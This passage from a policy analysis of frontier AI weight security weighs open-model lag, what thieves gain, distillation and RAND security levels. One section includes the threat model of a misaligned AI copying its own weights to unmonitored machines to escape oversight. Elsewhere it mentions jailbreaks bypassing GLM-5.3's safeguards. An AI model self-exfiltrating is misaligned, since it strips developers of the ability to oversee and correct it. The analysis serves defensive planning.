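| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open models, general ability, since January 2023 | About 3 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3); 7 index points |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months; 8 index points (90% interval 7 to 11) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
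| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open models, length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best US open model | 177 days |
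| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | Average 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

Most of these estimates put the best open models three to seven months behind. Differences of a month or two within that range probably mean little, because the estimates depend so much on the method. Epoch, for instance, rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model when it came out in 2024, while Raschka put it 71 days behind. Epoch's figures also suggest that open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite.

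AISI's range for hacking comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests.

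It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. On AISI's tests, it has narrowed from the six to ten months found for most of 2025. Epoch's estimate rose slightly between October and May, but Epoch changed its method in between. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months for general ability, using other groups' data. The lag in months can also shrink because leading models are improving faster, even if open models get no closer in ability. Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and converted this to 4.4 months by assuming that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, the same ratio comes to about 2.9 months.

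Chinese developers have trailed the leading models by an average of seven months since 2023, compared with Epoch's three-month average for open models over much the same period. The longest gap was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Some of the best open models were then American, and Epoch was stricter with Chinese models, counting them as equal only within one index point. The best open model is now Chinese, so the lead over open models and the public lead over China are both about three months.

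### Why tests may understate the gap

Epoch thinks its estimate is probably too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

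Developers can train for tests they know. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, to appear close behind. But he thinks it naive to attribute their success to this, and calls the models genuinely strong. He expects open models to struggle more as closed labs move into work such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more often private and good tests are scarce.

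Tests also go out of date. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each benchmark suits models from a particular era, so no single set can compare models across several years. CAISI's mathematics tests, for example, can no longer show much of a gap, because every model in the comparison scored 95% or more.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them, which would make the gap look longer than it is. On balance, the true gap is still probably longer than the headline figures, perhaps closer to six months than three, but nothing here suggests that it is several years.

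### Models that labs have not released

The public lag starts when a lab releases a model, though the lab may have had it for months. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and an open model matches it in November. The public lag is four months, but a thief who took the weights in January would have had that capability ten months before anyone relying on open models.

According to Commey, a model of this kind, IM1, was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI used it only for internal research. If AI starts to automate AI research, a lab will have more reason to keep its best model to itself, and the lag between the best public models and open ones will be an even poorer guide to what a thief could gain.

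Rival developers have unreleased models as well. A Chinese company that steals an American lab's internal model gains only the difference between that model and its own best one, which may also be private. A thief with nothing better than open models, such as a criminal group or a small state, gains the full ten months.

The argument from a small lead therefore weakens the case for extra spending to protect models already on sale far more than the case for protecting models still inside the lab. A funder who accepts the argument might still pay for security in the research environment.

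### What a few months are worth to defenders

Even a short lead gives defenders time to prepare. For example, AISI argues that people with access to the best closed models can find and fix security weaknesses before attackers get similar hacking abilities without the safeguards.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to selected defenders. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Five months after the announcement, these Anthropic researchers judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison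 isn't neutral.

If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week, attackers could have used it to look for the same flaws that defenders were just starting to look for. The five-month lead was therefore worth protecting, at least for a model with this capability. This case is the best evidence against the claim that a few months make little difference.

The value of a lead over open models depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws they find and get those fixes to users. A published fix can help attackers until users install it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to produce working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. A five-month lead protects most people if fixes usually reach users within four months,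 but far fewer if they take a year.

The argument also applies better to hacking than to some other dangers. Software companies can issue a fix in days, but preparing for a new biological weapon may require vaccines or changes to buildings, which take years. A three-month delay would still prevent biological attacks during that time, but it would leave the world little better prepared afterwards.

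### Whether open models will keep coming

Open models will soon match today's leading ones only if some developer keeps publishing models that good, and developers can stop. Meta, which built the open Llama models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an interface it controls. Alibaba, another major publisher of open models, did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus.

So far, other developers have filled the gap. Mozilla reported in September that a major American lab had returned to open weights and that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December. Open models may also keep improving because, as Lambert points out, developers behind the frontier can buy training materials at a steep discount some time after the leading labs pay full price.

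If nobody published a better open model after 3 December 2026, the lag would grow from 93 days to 458 days (about 15 months) within a year. Security would then do much more to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small states. It might do no more than before against China, whose companies could keep improving their models in private. Better security could also lengthen the lag, to the extent that open developers now keep up through distillation and leaked know-how.

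### Whom withholding delays

Keeping weights private delays everyone who can't get the capability another way, which can include defenders. Commey reports that when Hugging Face staff investigated the July attack, they first tried commercial models, which refused to process records containing real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

Commey builds a mathematical model of this problem. A lab has an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and must choose among four policies:

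- keep the weights private and control who can use the model;
- give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately with safeguards;
- publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

While the weights are private, sophisticated adversaries (such as states and organised criminals) and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait 1.43 years. Commey then calculates how long each group can expect to have access, giving less weight to later years through a discount rate, ρ:

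A = λ ÷ (ρ × (λ + ρ))

A group's access, A, increases with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, the baseline advantage is 0.18 years, or about two months.

This result doesn't show that labs should publish. Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, have few substitutes, so publication gives them nearly the full capability, and nobody can recall published weights. In Commey's baseline, giving defenders a head start did best, slightly ahead of publishing with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6%, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey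 chose. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones.

The model makes large simplifications. It treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, assumes the groups search independently, and leaves its user to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do. Most importantly, nobody has measured how fast adversaries or defenders find substitutes. The lags between release dates don't measure this, because a group may obtain an AI model long before it can use it well, or may never manage to run it.

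Commey's model is about publication, but it also helps in thinking about theft. People who want labs to publish to help defenders still have a reason to oppose theft, because it gives the weights to the thief and not to defenders. The adversaries' λ of 0.95 is the sum of the rates of several routes, including theft. Eliminating theft would raise their average wait from 1.05 years to 2.2 years if theft accounts for 0.5 of that total, but to just under 1.2 years if it accounts for only 0.1.

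Commey's formula for a head start helps to compare security with other work. It gives the chance that a defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. Suppose that a comparable open model will end the head start after five months, and that adversaries' other routes have a combined rate of 0.95 per year, of which theft makes up 0.5. With Commey's baseline speed for defenders, the chance of success is 55%. Eliminating theft raises it to 60%, while doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 77%. If no open model were coming, eliminating theft would achieve more, raising the chance from 72% to 85%. These numbers are only illustrative, but when open models are close behind, helping defenders install fixes faster may do more than preventing theft.

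## What a thief gains from stolen weights

Stolen weights are worth only as much as their advantage over the best model the thief could have used without stealing. Most thieves could download an open-weight model, which will be a few months behind the best, or pay for access to a leading model, through a reseller if the developer doesn't serve their country. Large companies and major states could also train their own.

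Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists reasons someone might steal them. He calls the post hastily written, but it is a good place to start because he doubts several of the motives himself.

### Selling access or copies

Money is a weak motive for stealing weights. A thief could run the model and charge for access, but Banerjee expects this to fail because a state such as Russia has too few AI chips to match OpenAI's prices. A stolen model that was unreleased and better value than anything on sale might sell well until its developer released it too.

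Resellers can also make money from leading models without stealing them. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market in which Chinese customers buy access to Claude at as much as 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, splitting subscriptions between customers and selling logs of customers' conversations. By contrast, someone using stolen weights would have to pay for the chips to run them.

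The thief could instead sell the file to another government. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more but gives reasons to doubt it. Open models are close behind, and he assumes only countries racing to build advanced AI would buy. Each buyer could also pass on copies, which would make a second sale harder. These doubts are much weaker for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, because a buyer can't get anything similar elsewhere.

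### Misuse by thieves with few chips

A thief with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching. Anyone can do this with open models, so the thief gains only the dangerous abilities that open models still lack.

In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on securing weights, said this kind of abuse worried him most. He expected the worry to remain after the developer moved on to a better model, since someone could still use the old one to do something terrible. That seems right, but the theft stops mattering once an open model has the same dangerous ability.

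Some people object that a small group could do little with stolen weights because it lacks computing power. Running thousands of copies as a research workforce, or training a more capable successor, might take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. A terrorist group or a poor state doesn't have them and would struggle to buy or rent them secretly. On this view, only a theft by a major power changes much.

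The objection works for uses on that scale. But a small thief can still misuse the weights in ways that need little computing, to get a small amount of information that remains useful after the model is switched off. This takes only enough chips to run one copy for a short time, which costs far less than training a model. How much this matters depends on which catastrophe a person fears. Someone who expects human extinction to come from misaligned AI, and thinks terrorists very unlikely to cause it, can accept this reply to the objection and still give h, the harm from extra holders, a low value.

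Banerjee isn't worried about weak attackers, since states are more capable and more frightening. But some states are better at hacking than at building data centres, so they might be able to steal a model but not run it at scale. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay on AI and national security, names Russia, Iran and North Korea as capable hackers that could end up with stolen models.

Activists might also steal a model to publish it, which would give every small group access at once. Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to manage the theft. A state would have good reason not to publish a stolen model. The developer could recognise it, for instance by having trained it to respond to a secret passphrase, and exposure of the theft would harm the state's diplomatic relations.

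Banerjee's list of possible thieves also includes the model itself. A misaligned AI might copy its own weights to computers its developer doesn't monitor. It would gain freedom from oversight, though the copy would still need chips to run on. Access to an open model wouldn't give it that freedom, so security against this kind of theft is just as useful when rivals are close behind.

### A model that speeds up research

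Banerjee thinks a thief would gain the most from stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has a GPT-8 that it uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast. A thief could run GPT-8 to get the same speedup, which would make it much easier for a lagging country to overtake the leader. *Situational Awareness* describes the same fear, that China could steal an automated AI researcher and use it to automate its own research, which would erase the American lead even if China had been far behind.

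A fivefold speed-up is well beyond what labs seem to have now. METR put Anthropic's progress in October at about twice its historical rate, and not all of that came from AI. A bigger problem is that the speed-up belongs to the model and the lab's chips together, and the thief gets only the model. AI research consists partly of thinking, coding and analysis, which a model can speed up, and partly of experiments and training runs, which have to wait for chips. If f is the share of the thief's research time spent waiting for chips, and the model does everything else five times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

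S = 1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ 5)

The table applies this to a project that would take the thief 12 months without the stolen model.

| Time spent waiting for chips | Overall speed-up | Months needed | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 10.1 | 1.9 |

A better model doesn't much shorten the wait for chips. If that wait takes up six months of a year, even a model that did all the other work instantly would save only six months.

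Running the stolen model also takes up chips. If it uses a fifth of the thief's chips, each experiment takes 25% longer. The saving in the 50% case then drops from 4.8 months to 3.3. In the 80% case the project takes 12.5 months, longer than without the stolen model, so a sensible thief would run fewer copies. But if the model is a good researcher, it might choose better experiments or find ways to run them on fewer chips, which would reduce f.

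Chinese developers probably belong towards the bottom of the table. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the law and policy site Just Security, gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14%. But several American companies share that 74%, while the Chinese government could put much of the country's 14% into one project. *Situational Awareness* also said that China might eventually build more than the United States.

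A thief with fewer chips would also fall behind again after the theft. Suppose the leader can build its next model in four months, and a thief with a fifth of the chips needs 20 months. The thief catches up on the day of the theft but finishes the next model 16 months after the leader does. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again. Banerjee points out that a lab would tighten its security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance. A patient spy agency might therefore wait for the model that matters most.

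### Why know-how is harder to contain

Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but not much about how the developer trained it. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief could extract some of the lab's secrets by questioning it. Banerjee also thinks that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of those secrets already.

A shortage of chips limits what a thief gains from stolen weights, and algorithmic insights ease it because better methods need fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a halving of computing needs every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain a year. Suppose a thief steals a year's worth of insights, and these cut the time its experiments spend on chips to a third. If the thief had been spending 80% of its time waiting for chips, the insights would save 6.4 months of the 12-month project, the stolen model 1.9,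 and both together 8.3. If it had been spending 25%, the insights would save only two months and the model 7.2. A thief short of chips therefore gains more from know-how than from weights, and the reverse is true of a thief short of researchers. Anthropic describes Chinese labs as having world-class talent but too little computing power. If that is right, they may have more to gain from American know-how than from a single model.

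*Situational Awareness* made a stronger claim in 2024, that the secrets would be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. It warned that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep the breakthroughs secret. The public lead is now a few months, which could mean that the breakthroughs leaked or that Chinese labs made the same discoveries themselves. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said that efficiency was much more central to research at Chinese labs than at American ones, largely out of necessity. A lab gains little by stealing an insight it would soon have found anyway, so such insights aren't worth much effort to protect.

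RAND's framework for protecting insights draws on a May 2025 workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which insights can leak. Most also apply to weights, but six are specific to insights, including former employees, questions slipped into a friendly conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder. From SL2 upwards, RAND expects labs to keep weights only on servers. Labs can't confine insights this way because researchers need them on their laptops, in their messages and in their heads.

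The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They worried most about human sources, including staff who give things away by accident, for example in conversation, which technical controls can do little to prevent.

The main defence is to divide the know-how so that few people hold much of it. At the second of RAND's five security levels, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, and the fourth separates them with encryption so that no single insider can collect everything. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This is especially hard on AI research, which often requires people to combine ideas from several areas. The experts mostly accepted that strong protection was both necessary and burdensome,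 but they disagreed about whether it was worth the burden.

*Situational Awareness* was more hopeful. It guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough, and pointed out that some trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour. Those firms show that a company can keep such secrets from its competitors, but they are weaker evidence that it could keep them from a state willing to bribe or threaten staff.

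### What distillation gives away

Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability by training on its outputs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed campaigns to seven Chinese labs, with over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone between May and July, and over 23 million by Moonshot.

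The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in their September advisory about six Chinese firms, calling distillation the core of those firms' strategy and saying the Chinese government was probably aware of it. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too.

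The evidence that Chinese labs distil American models on a large scale is fairly strong, but it is less certain that their progress depends on it. Anthropic competes with these companies, and a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, which is odd because OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until that August.

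Experiments suggest that distillation works much better for some abilities than for others. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on the step-by-step reasoning of three commercial models. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1% to 52–55%, compared with only 3% after training on questions and answers alone. On a harder set of problems, training on the reasoning raised its score to 12–16%, only slightly more than the 11% it reached with questions and answers alone.

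Developers have responded by hiding the reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, describes Anthropic's own tests, in which a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Summaries therefore make distillation less useful but don't prevent it from working. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's newer methods had cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%.

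It is too early to know whether this will slow Chinese labs down. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, but probably trained it largely on data from before the new defences. Distillers can also switch to a less protected developer. Anthropic found that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, stopped trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Uren, writing before the October results, expected government action to have little effect because the grey market earns money from so many ordinary users.

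Distillers can only copy a model they can access. Anthropic had seen no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. To match a model that a lab keeps entirely to itself, a rival has to steal the weights, steal the know-how or do the research. But rivals can get more than training data from a released model. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models and to research model architectures, so it got some of the research speed-up Banerjee describes without stealing anything.

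### Which routes are worth guarding

A lab can lose its lead in several ways, and blocking one of them preserves only as much of the lead as the others allow. Suppose a rival would need 12 months to match a new model with no help, four months with distillation and stolen know-how, and no time if it stole the weights. Protecting only the weights would preserve a four-month lead. Protecting everything except the weights would preserve no lead, because the rival could still steal them. Blocking all the routes would preserve the full 12 months.

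People can draw opposite conclusions from this. Someone who thinks labs can keep their know-how secret at a reasonable cost should want a broader programme, since closing the other routes adds eight months once the weights are safe. Someone who thinks know-how will always leak should count only the four months (m in the formula), and may prefer to spend the money on alignment research. Better evidence about the strength of weight security wouldn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether labs can contain know-how.

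Weight security looks more valuable for an unreleased model, because rivals can't distill a model they can't query. If a rival would need eight months to catch up using stolen know-how alone, guarding the weights protects an eight-month lead, instead of the four months it would protect if the rival could also distill the model.

Protecting weights also looks more worthwhile to someone who mainly fears small groups. Such groups can't do much with a training method and lack the chips to distil a frontier model, so they need the finished weights. But they may still benefit from what others copy. Anthropic found that Zhipu tried to copy American models' hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. Someone worried about small groups therefore has reason to fund customer monitoring as well as weight protection.

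A lab that has just stopped rivals from distilling its model should also expect more attempts to steal the weights. If the October defences hold and rivals can no longer learn much from Claude's answers, they will have more reason to steal its weights.

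## Whether a state attacker can be stopped

Some people want labs to be secure but rank security low, because they think a determined state will get in whatever a lab does. In the formula, they set d, the share of theft risk that a security programme removes, close to zero. Others think labs could keep out nearly everyone if they accepted the trade-offs. The two sides often disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by "stopping a state".

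### What counts as stopping a state

The claim that a state attacker can be stopped needs to specify how much effort the state makes, how long the defence has to hold, what the lab has to give up, and how likely the thief is to get caught. A version precise enough to argue about is that a lab can keep a model's weights from one OC5 operation for two years, with 80% probability, while its researchers continue to use the model every day. Without the condition about daily use, a lab could meet the standard by deleting the weights.

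If three governments each mounted such an operation, and the defences had an independent 80% chance of stopping each one, they would stop all three only 51% of the time. But a lab with a one-year lead needs only a year of protection. If the risk is steady, the same defences would have an 89% chance of holding off a single operation for that year.

This version of the claim leaves out the risk of getting caught. A state that steals the weights unnoticed can come back for the next model, but if it is caught, it may face retaliation and tighter defences at the lab. The claim also covers only theft, and an attacker can still do serious harm by sabotaging a model without stealing it.

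### What the most capable states can spend

RAND assumes that the 1,000 or so people behind an OC5 operation have skills years ahead of anything publicly known, in espionage and physical break-ins as well as hacking. The billion-dollar budget has a precedent in Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and reportedly cost about that much.

The public figures on state hacking are old and incomplete, but they indicate its scale. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. An FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. A billion-dollar operation, even spread over several years, would therefore be a large commitment for North Korea and a noticeable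 one for the United States. The leading states can afford a few such operations at a time, but not one against every company that interests them.

The price of a single operation can be misleading, though, because states reuse the tools and networks of access they build. Adding one more target may therefore cost far less than starting from nothing. States also stockpile zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed.

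A state also doesn't have to attack the part of a lab that the lab defends best. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with media software on an employee's personal computer, through a flaw that its maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND's list of routes to the weights includes bribing or extorting staff and placing a spy among job candidates. Gekker and colleagues report that states are already recruiting insiders and using deceptive applications for remote jobs to get at American AI technology. They consider this too much of a threat for the commercial background checks that most technology companies use.

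### Where RAND's experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, security staff from frontier labs and specialists in insider threats. They largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include and differed over details of SL3. Their disagreement about SL4 and SL5 was more fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

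Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The experts also disagreed about limiting how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought this was a very useful defence that would interfere little with legitimate work, but others thought it was ineffective and harmful.

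Opinions varied least on ordinary hacking and most on physical access, suppliers, human spies and other methods that few attackers use or few academics study, as one would expect if most of the evidence is secret. More such interviews probably wouldn't settle the matter, but expensive attempts to break into a working SL4 or SL5 system might.

The feasibility scores in RAND's report measure whether an attacker could complete one useful step against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection, so a high score for a state doesn't show that the state would beat SL5. But RAND warned that the scores might underestimate the threat, since capable states probably have methods that outsiders don't know about.

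An expensive push for SL5 makes most sense to someone who thinks the top attackers would beat SL4 but would often fail against SL5. If SL3 is enough, a lab should finish SL3 and spend the rest of its money elsewhere. If nothing stops the best attackers, a lab should choose the level that keeps out everyone else, which might be SL4.

### The case for giving up

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, uses "security doomer" to mean someone who thinks labs can't protect AI systems from sophisticated states, or can't do so without slowing research too much. He doesn't hold this view, but he calls it reasonable and sets out the case for it.

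A state attacker needs only one way into a frontier lab, and there are many. The lab's systems change constantly and depend on hardware, data and code from many suppliers. Many people need access to do their jobs, and any of them might be a spy or give in to threats. Attackers have succeeded against targets with more experience of espionage. Chinese hackers, for example, took millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office.

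Every remedy also slows the lab down. Fewer people can contribute if access to the weights is restricted, and fewer look at each problem if teams can't share what they know. Requiring a security clearance for everyone would exclude many of the foreign researchers that American labs rely on. Brundage thinks a company only a few months ahead could not accept measures that cut its speed by half. A lab with a three-month lead would lose it in six months at that pace.

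Some remedies could also create new weaknesses. SL5 puts strong limits on outside software, so a lab might have to write its own replacements for widely used tools. These would probably be less tested than the popular versions, whose flaws many users and attackers have already exposed. A lab might also find the strictest isolation unworkable, settle for something weaker, and still tell the public that it had reached SL5.

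### Protecting only the weights

Brundage proposes protecting less. He expects that guarding most algorithmic insights would cost too much because they leak so easily. Weights are easier to protect. Hardly anyone needs to handle the file directly, since even researchers can usually work with a model through a restricted interface. The file is also very large, so it is slow to copy through a connection with a speed limit.

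The effect of a speed limit on outgoing data depends heavily on how many people use the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Sending that much data takes 23 days at one megabyte per second and more than six years at ten kilobytes per second. A public service that handles 100,000 conversations at once, and sends 200 bytes of text per second in each, normally sends out 20 megabytes per second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as 1% of that output would have the whole model in less than four months. If the lab used the model only internally, for 1,000 conversations at once, the same theft would take about 32 years.

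These figures are illustrative, and a thief could shorten the times by compressing the file or finding a second connection. They help explain how experts could disagree so much about output limits. They also suggest that a lab can protect an internal model more easily than one it sells. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) similarly judges that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. This helps security because unreleased models are usually the ones most worth stealing. But a lab that runs huge numbers of AI agents on its internal model will also produce a lot of output, and so lose some of this advantage.

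Brundage also gives two examples of successful protection. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, even though armed forces have to keep these weapons ready to use. The organisations that underpin secure internet connections routinely keep their most valuable cryptographic keys safe, even though billions of people depend on those keys every day.

Neither comparison is very close. A stolen bomb is gone from where it was stored, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. A file of weights is more like a bomb design, and Soviet spies stole American bomb designs in the 1940s. The keys are a better comparison because they are also data in constant use. However, a small, simple device can hold a key and do everything the key is needed for, while a frontier model runs on many chips and a lot of software. RAND recommended developing similar devices for AI, but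 they would have to do a much harder job.

Brundage defines success as making weights much more expensive to steal than to recreate. This standard makes sense for a rival that could build the model itself, but it works less well for a state without enough advanced chips, which can't afford to recreate the model and so may be willing to pay a great deal to steal it.

He also thinks labs, governments and philanthropists could share the costs. His two priorities are confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while chips process it, and free, well-documented designs for interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it. Both could help every developer, but no single company has much reason to pay for the benefit to its competitors. Outside money might therefore add more here than in a lab's own security budget.

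Brundage's reply is convincing as an argument that weight security is possible in principle. But he also says that progress on secure AI is not keeping up with progress in AI, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect an attacker to steal the weights before they are secure.

### Delay, failed attempts and getting caught

Someone who expects a state attacker to succeed eventually can still value delaying the theft. In an interview collected by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that security is a matter of degree, which relies on the idea that a lab with powerful AI could do a lot in a few months.

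Defences can prolong a leader's advantage even against a thief that would eventually succeed if it could keep trying. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and each theft attempt takes four months. If the first attempt always works, the leader keeps its lead for four months. If each attempt has a one-in-two chance of working, the lead lasts seven months on average. If the chance is one in four, the average is just over nine months, more than double the lead when the first attempt always works.

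The example favors the lab by assuming that the thief starts only when the model is finished. States can break in years earlier and wait. RAND notes that the majority of the most persistent, well-resourced intrusions go undiscovered for years. An intruder already inside when training ends could take the weights on the first day. So the argument from delay works best for a lab that looks hard for existing intruders, or moves its most valuable work into a new, isolated building before the important model exists.

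Karnofsky also distinguishes stealing a model undetected from stealing one at the risk of exposure. If governments set up a system for monitoring dangerous AI, they could also use it to find stolen models and punish the thief. That would require someone willing to impose a punishment that matters. China's dismissal of American allegations about distillation suggests that an accusation alone may not deter much, though distillation is less serious than a state breaking into a lab.

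Detecting a theft is useful even if nobody punishes it. A leading lab that doesn't know its weights were stolen might slow down for safety, believing it has a year's lead, when the thief already has the same model. If it knows, it can change its plans, warn its government and stop the thief from taking the next model. Detection may also be easier than prevention, because the thief has to avoid being noticed at every step.

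Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that someone who thinks companies can't be secure could favour not training the models, or training them inside the National Security Agency. Karnofsky replied that the first would need everyone in the world to agree permanently, and that if the agency can be secure, a company can probably learn to be with enough effort. On the second point he underrates what a government can do that a company can't, such as vetting staff with intelligence records. But both replies are useful for ranking security, because pessimism about it counts in favour of other work only if that work looks more promising, and a lasting worldwide ban on training may be harder to achieve than securing a building.

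### If the best attackers always win

Someone can believe that no lab will ever stop an OC5 operation and still rank security highly, as long as they also believe it matters who else gets the model.

The invented numbers below show how. "Harm" means the additional harm each thief would cause, in arbitrary units, and the programme does nothing against the best attackers.

| Attacker | Chance of theft now | Chance with the programme | Harm from a theft | Expected harm removed |
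|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-priority state operation | 90% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Ordinary state operation | 60% | 20% | 10 | 4 |
| Criminal group or insider | 30% | 10% | 20 | 4 |

Without the programme, the expected harm is 21 units. The programme reduces it by eight units, or 38%, even though the most capable state is as likely to succeed as before. Theft by criminals does more harm in this example because a major government would probably guard its copy, whereas criminals might sell theirs to anyone.

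The result depends on the last two rows. Someone who worries only about a rival superpower catching up would set both close to zero, and the programme would be worth little to them unless it at least delayed the superpower. In the formula, they care about m, the lead that a theft erases, while a programme that stops only weaker thieves mainly reduces h, the harm from extra holders.

A state that steals the model may also fail to keep it safe. Its copy becomes another target, and its security may be worse than the lab's. It might also share the model with allies or its own companies. If the state's copy is likely to be stolen in turn, keeping criminals out of the lab prevents less harm than the table suggests. It still delays them, because they have to wait for the state's copy to leak.

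This reasoning favours bringing every company with a frontier model up to SL3 or SL4 rather than campaigning for SL5, since a criminal group will target the least secure one. Reaching SL3 or SL4 also costs less per lab and takes less time.

### What the record shows

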